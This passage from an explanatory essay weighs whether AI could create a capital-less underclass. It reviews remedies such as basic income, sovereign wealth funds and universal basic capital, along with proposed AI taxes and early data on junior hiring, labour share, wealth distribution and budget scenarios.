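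The Italian version of the essay, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, puts this group's income from capital at $20,548 a person, or about $82,000 for a family of four, which is close to the median American household's total income. Without their salaries, such families would be much poorer but not part of an underclass, provided that their investments kept paying. The danger is far greater for the 60% of American households that have almost no income from capital.

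Milanović takes the idea further in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, which imagines a society of four classes. They range from an underclass to "technolords" (the term used in the summary of the Spanish version, *El nuevo mundo distópico-utópico de la Inteligencia Artificial*), and the middle class is gone. Milanović also warns that the effects of AI may be impossible to predict. The essay with Gilman opens with an example of a failed prediction. In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham announced that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class, but the managers became capitalists.

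### Income or ownership?

Trammell and Ho rank the main remedies by how much control they would give citizens over capital, leaving aside how governments would raise the money. One is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. Another is universal basic capital (UBC), which gives everyone income-producing assets of their own, such as shares.

| Remedy | What people receive | What control they have |
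|---|---|---|
| UBI | Cash | They elect politicians, who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash, as in Alaska, or public services, as in Norway | The state also votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| UBC | Shares or other assets | They vote as shareholders themselves |
| UBC with "kill switches" | Machines or buildings with an off switch | They can stop production |

Owning shares in a company has a practical advantage over taxing it, because shareholders, whether citizens or a state fund, still get their dividends if the company moves abroad. Ownership is therefore a partial answer to capital flight, although the state would have to obtain the shares first.

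The argument for cash is that people can decide for themselves how to use it. Anyone who distrusts future governments could spend the UBI on shares. Trammell and Ho still see reasons to hand out capital. Many people might save too little, and widespread ownership could protect everyone from a few owners with too much power. A large public fund might also earn more than millions of small investors. Under UBC, the state might have to restrict sales, because people who sold everything would be left without capital.

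If Borretti is right, a citizen's shares are as easy to cancel as a billionaire's. Kill switches would be harder to take away, and people could use them as workers now use strikes. But they would also give millions of people the means to disable vital infrastructure. Trammell and Ho mention "immense risks" and use the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in May 2026 to explore universal basic capital (ZNetwork, *AI populism could redeem the AI transition*).

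Most American proposals are for taxes. In *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists options from levies on chips and data centres to public ownership.

Warren argued in May that the tax code rewards companies for replacing people, because they pay payroll tax on workers but get tax breaks on equipment. She wants higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a wealth tax, and a tax on the energy data centres use, with bigger centres paying more. The money would pay for health care, education, unemployment insurance and a jobs guarantee. She had reintroduced a wealth tax bill in March. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren*, it would tax the 260,000 Americans worth more than $50 million at 2% a year.

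Such taxes could finance support, which is relevant to claim 4, but they would hardly slow the growth of large fortunes after AGI. A fortune that earns 5% a year still grows by almost 3% after a 2% tax. If returns rose to 50%, it would grow by 47%. The jobs guarantee makes most sense if claim 1 proves only partly true and people still have useful work to do.

Other Democrats followed with narrower plans. In August Senator Ron Wyden proposed a tax of a few per cent on data centres' gross receipts, in a white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026). In September Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, described a bill that would tax tokens, the units of data that AI models process. The bill would fund work in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment.

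Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has already raised the risk of capital flight, telling Roll Call that if the United States taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere" (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Fellow Republican Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". Amodei has advised billionaires to support a well-designed tax, arguing that the alternative is "a bad version designed by a mob".

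Since July 2026, Virginia has taxed data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which *The AI Mirror* (2026) describes as a first for any state. The tax expires after two years, and the state can keep at most $600 million a year for its general fund. Virginia's legislators still answer to voters with jobs, so the tax is weak evidence of how a government would treat people whose work it no longer needed.

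## What data on jobs and wealth show so far

Researchers in the United States and France have looked for job losses caused by AI and found little change in total employment. The problems they have found mostly affect young people looking for a first office job.

### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence on claim 1 comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could do their tasks, then measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

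Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three groups, so it fell by about 19% relative to the less exposed jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them.

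AI is not the only possible cause, because interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. But the gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. The losses are also greatest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them, a pattern that interest rates would not explain.

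Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 after an adjustment for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, the adjustment hides part of its effect. The smaller figure is more accurate if graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

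There are two more reasons for caution. Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic, and 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 just reversed that boom. ADP's clients also aren't typical of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

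Other studies also find that young people are having a harder time. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by field of study. Among those whose degrees were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This is compatible with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that base pay changed little, because a computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop earns less even if programmers' salaries don't fall. A review from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions similar hiring effects in Britain.

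The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US report that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the researchers say that the missing workers were never hired.

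A comparison with an old trend includes every missing job, whatever the cause, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes. Their figures on job advertisements separate out industries that use AI widely. In those industries, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But those industries may also be the ones that overhired during the pandemic.

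*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen most in the occupations that AI can most easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

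Comparing firms takes into account which ones actually use AI, but companies that adopt it early may be growing for other reasons, which would hide job losses. Remote work complicates the comparison between occupations. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and links it to work that can be done from home being easier to automate. Hiring in those jobs could also have fallen because employers became reluctant to train beginners remotely.

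### Wages and profits

The labour share is the most direct measure of claim 2. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share of income has recently reached as much as 44% in American business outside farming, which leaves 56% for labour. The capital share is lower in the whole economy and has changed less.

Many things besides AI can change these shares. If people spend more on electricity and less on haircuts, capital's share rises even if machines haven't replaced any barbers. Equipment that wears out quickly also raises capital's share in the usual figures, because they count all of what a company earns from its computers, including the part that goes toward replacing them. The AI boom could therefore raise the measured capital share before AI replaces many workers, because companies own more chips that soon lose their value.

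New technology also favoured owners before generative AI. In the Financial Times, Shaw cites research on American patents from the early 2000s. Workers received 30 cents of every extra dollar a new invention brought in, and the other 70 cents became profit. Most of the workers' share went to employees who were already well paid.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is already holding down pay. It compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using data on how much people use Claude for each kind of work. After 2023, real wage growth in the high-use occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, and employment did not change detectably. The relative fall in wage growth was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and was not significant for top earners.

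Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with less hiring and little change in pay. Part of the difference may arise because an average for all ages can hide a fall in employment among the youngest. The disagreement about pay is harder to explain. Edlich and Slok's estimate of a 24.3% fall for service workers is so large that something other than AI probably contributed. Even if they are right, the total loss is $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each of the 5.8 million workers affected. That is roughly a thousandth of American GDP, too little to show up in the labour share.

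### Who owns shares and houses

Under claim 3, the number of people locked out would depend on how many own nothing when paid work ends. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many of them have borrowed against future wages. A young doctor with student loans is poor on paper today but will probably be well off at 50. If paid work disappeared, the doctor would still have the debt but no salary to repay it.

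In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all, a proportion that has been falling. Most of the others own few. In 2023, American households' shares in listed companies were divided like this:

| Households, by wealth | Part of all shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

On average, a household in the richest 1% owned about 2,700 times as much stock as one in the poorest half. Counting shareholders therefore makes stock ownership look much more widespread than it is.

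The growth of private companies from 8% to 19% of corporate capital is harder to interpret. The numbers come from Federal Reserve data on "closely held" firms, which include family businesses as well as AI start-ups, so they don't measure how much of the wealth from AI is out of small investors' reach.

The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own home. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would gain little value from full automation, because nobody needs it to make robots or run data centres. Land might become valuable one day, but most of a typical house's price is for the building or for being near other people. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

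This prediction concerns the house as an investment. A house would still save its owner from paying rent, which matters a great deal to someone without a wage. People with a mortgage would have much less protection, because they need an income to keep the house.

### Recovering from a lost job

There is no direct evidence on claim 3, because people can still work. The closest substitute is research on social mobility and on workers who lost their jobs to earlier technologies.

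In the presentation *Identifying Illinois' Highest Value Credential Opportunities*, Burning Glass Institute president Sigelman (2024) states that American mobility "has fallen precipitously", as measured by the share of 30-year-olds who earn more than their parents did at the same age. Most people who were 30 by 2024 had started work before ChatGPT existed, so AI can hardly explain the decline. But AI is arriving in a country where moving up has already become harder.

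*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), a paper on the American federal budget, collects evidence that losing a job can lower earnings for many years. Ten years after telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to have lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. Places that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained their former level of employment, but almost entirely because new people entered the local labour market, and few of the workers who had lost their jobs returned to work there.

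Employment can therefore be high overall even if some people never recover. Their children may be harmed too. Shaw cites research in which a fall in parents' wages harmed children's skills. But the operators' children could still look for other work, which wouldn't be possible in the world claim 3 describes.

Moving into better jobs may become harder well before that. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to leave shrinking occupations over the next decade. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale, while about 60% of the growing employment is in the top two-fifths. Only one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential. These are projections, and McKinsey also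 thinks the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

### Four scenarios for the next 30 years

Dynan and colleagues also calculated how the federal budget would change under four assumptions about AI. They started with official projections for productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then added faster growth and made assumptions about who would receive the extra income.

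| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income | 16% |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 16% |
| Lost jobs and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 16% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 35% |

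In the third scenario, about 3 million people are out of work at any given time. Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007.

In the fourth, the job losses are permanent and claim 2 holds for all the extra income. Suppose labour would otherwise have received 60% of GDP. If GDP is 35% larger and none of the increase goes to workers, labour's share drops to about 44%. People who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI, and people who lose them presumably become poorer.

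The budget results bear on claim 4. In every scenario, federal debt after 30 years is lower than officially projected, by 39% to 49% of GDP, so there would be some money for public support. But the fourth scenario reduces debt no more than the second, although it adds twice as much to productivity growth, because the United States taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15% on the new capital income, compared with 25.9% on the top fifth's income in general.

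Dynan and colleagues chose these numbers as illustrations and do not estimate how likely each scenario is. Even their harshest scenario is much milder than the full fear, because 94% of the people who would otherwise have had jobs still have them.

### Could AI spread expertise?

Dynan and colleagues leave out a more hopeful possibility, that AI helps people outside the top fifth most. They cite Cruces and colleagues (2026), who argue that AI can ease the difficulties with thinking tasks that hold back less educated people more than others. In the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Ahmed al-Shinqiti expands on Shaw's article and discusses a similar idea, that AI might shrink experts' advantage by making their knowledge available to everyone. Shaw stresses the danger that the gains will instead go to owners of capital and people who are already experts.

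Both writers draw on David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks the machine takes over. If AI does an accountant's data entry, the remaining work needs more expertise, so pay may rise while fewer people can do the job. If AI supplies the expert judgement, more people can do the job but it pays less. AI that supplies expertise could therefore open professions to newcomers while making those professions a less effective way to build wealth.

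The evidence is mixed. In a study by Anthropic, people who knew their field well got more complex work out of its coding tool than less experienced users did. Shaw reads this as higher returns for experts. Al-Shinqiti objects that the study did not measure pay, and that experts may simply take on harder projects. In American payroll data, entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from courses and textbooks, though this pattern largely overlaps with the pattern for education. AI may help beginners who have jobs catch up with their colleagues, while reducing the number of beginners firms hire.

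For claim 3, cheap expertise helps only as long as customers or employers still need a person to apply it.

### The limits of data on partial automation

All these figures come from economies where AI does a small part of the work. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, surveyed about 7,000 French companies early in the year. Among those with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, but mostly in limited or experimental ways, and only 31% of the companies using it had noticed a productivity gain. The companies expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment.

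The fear is about full automation, and nobody can safely extend today's trends that far. If wages collapse only late in the process, as in Korinek and Suh's 20-year simulation, the data will look reassuring until then. Today's data, including the fall in junior hiring, could also come from an economy in which AI never gets beyond routine office work.
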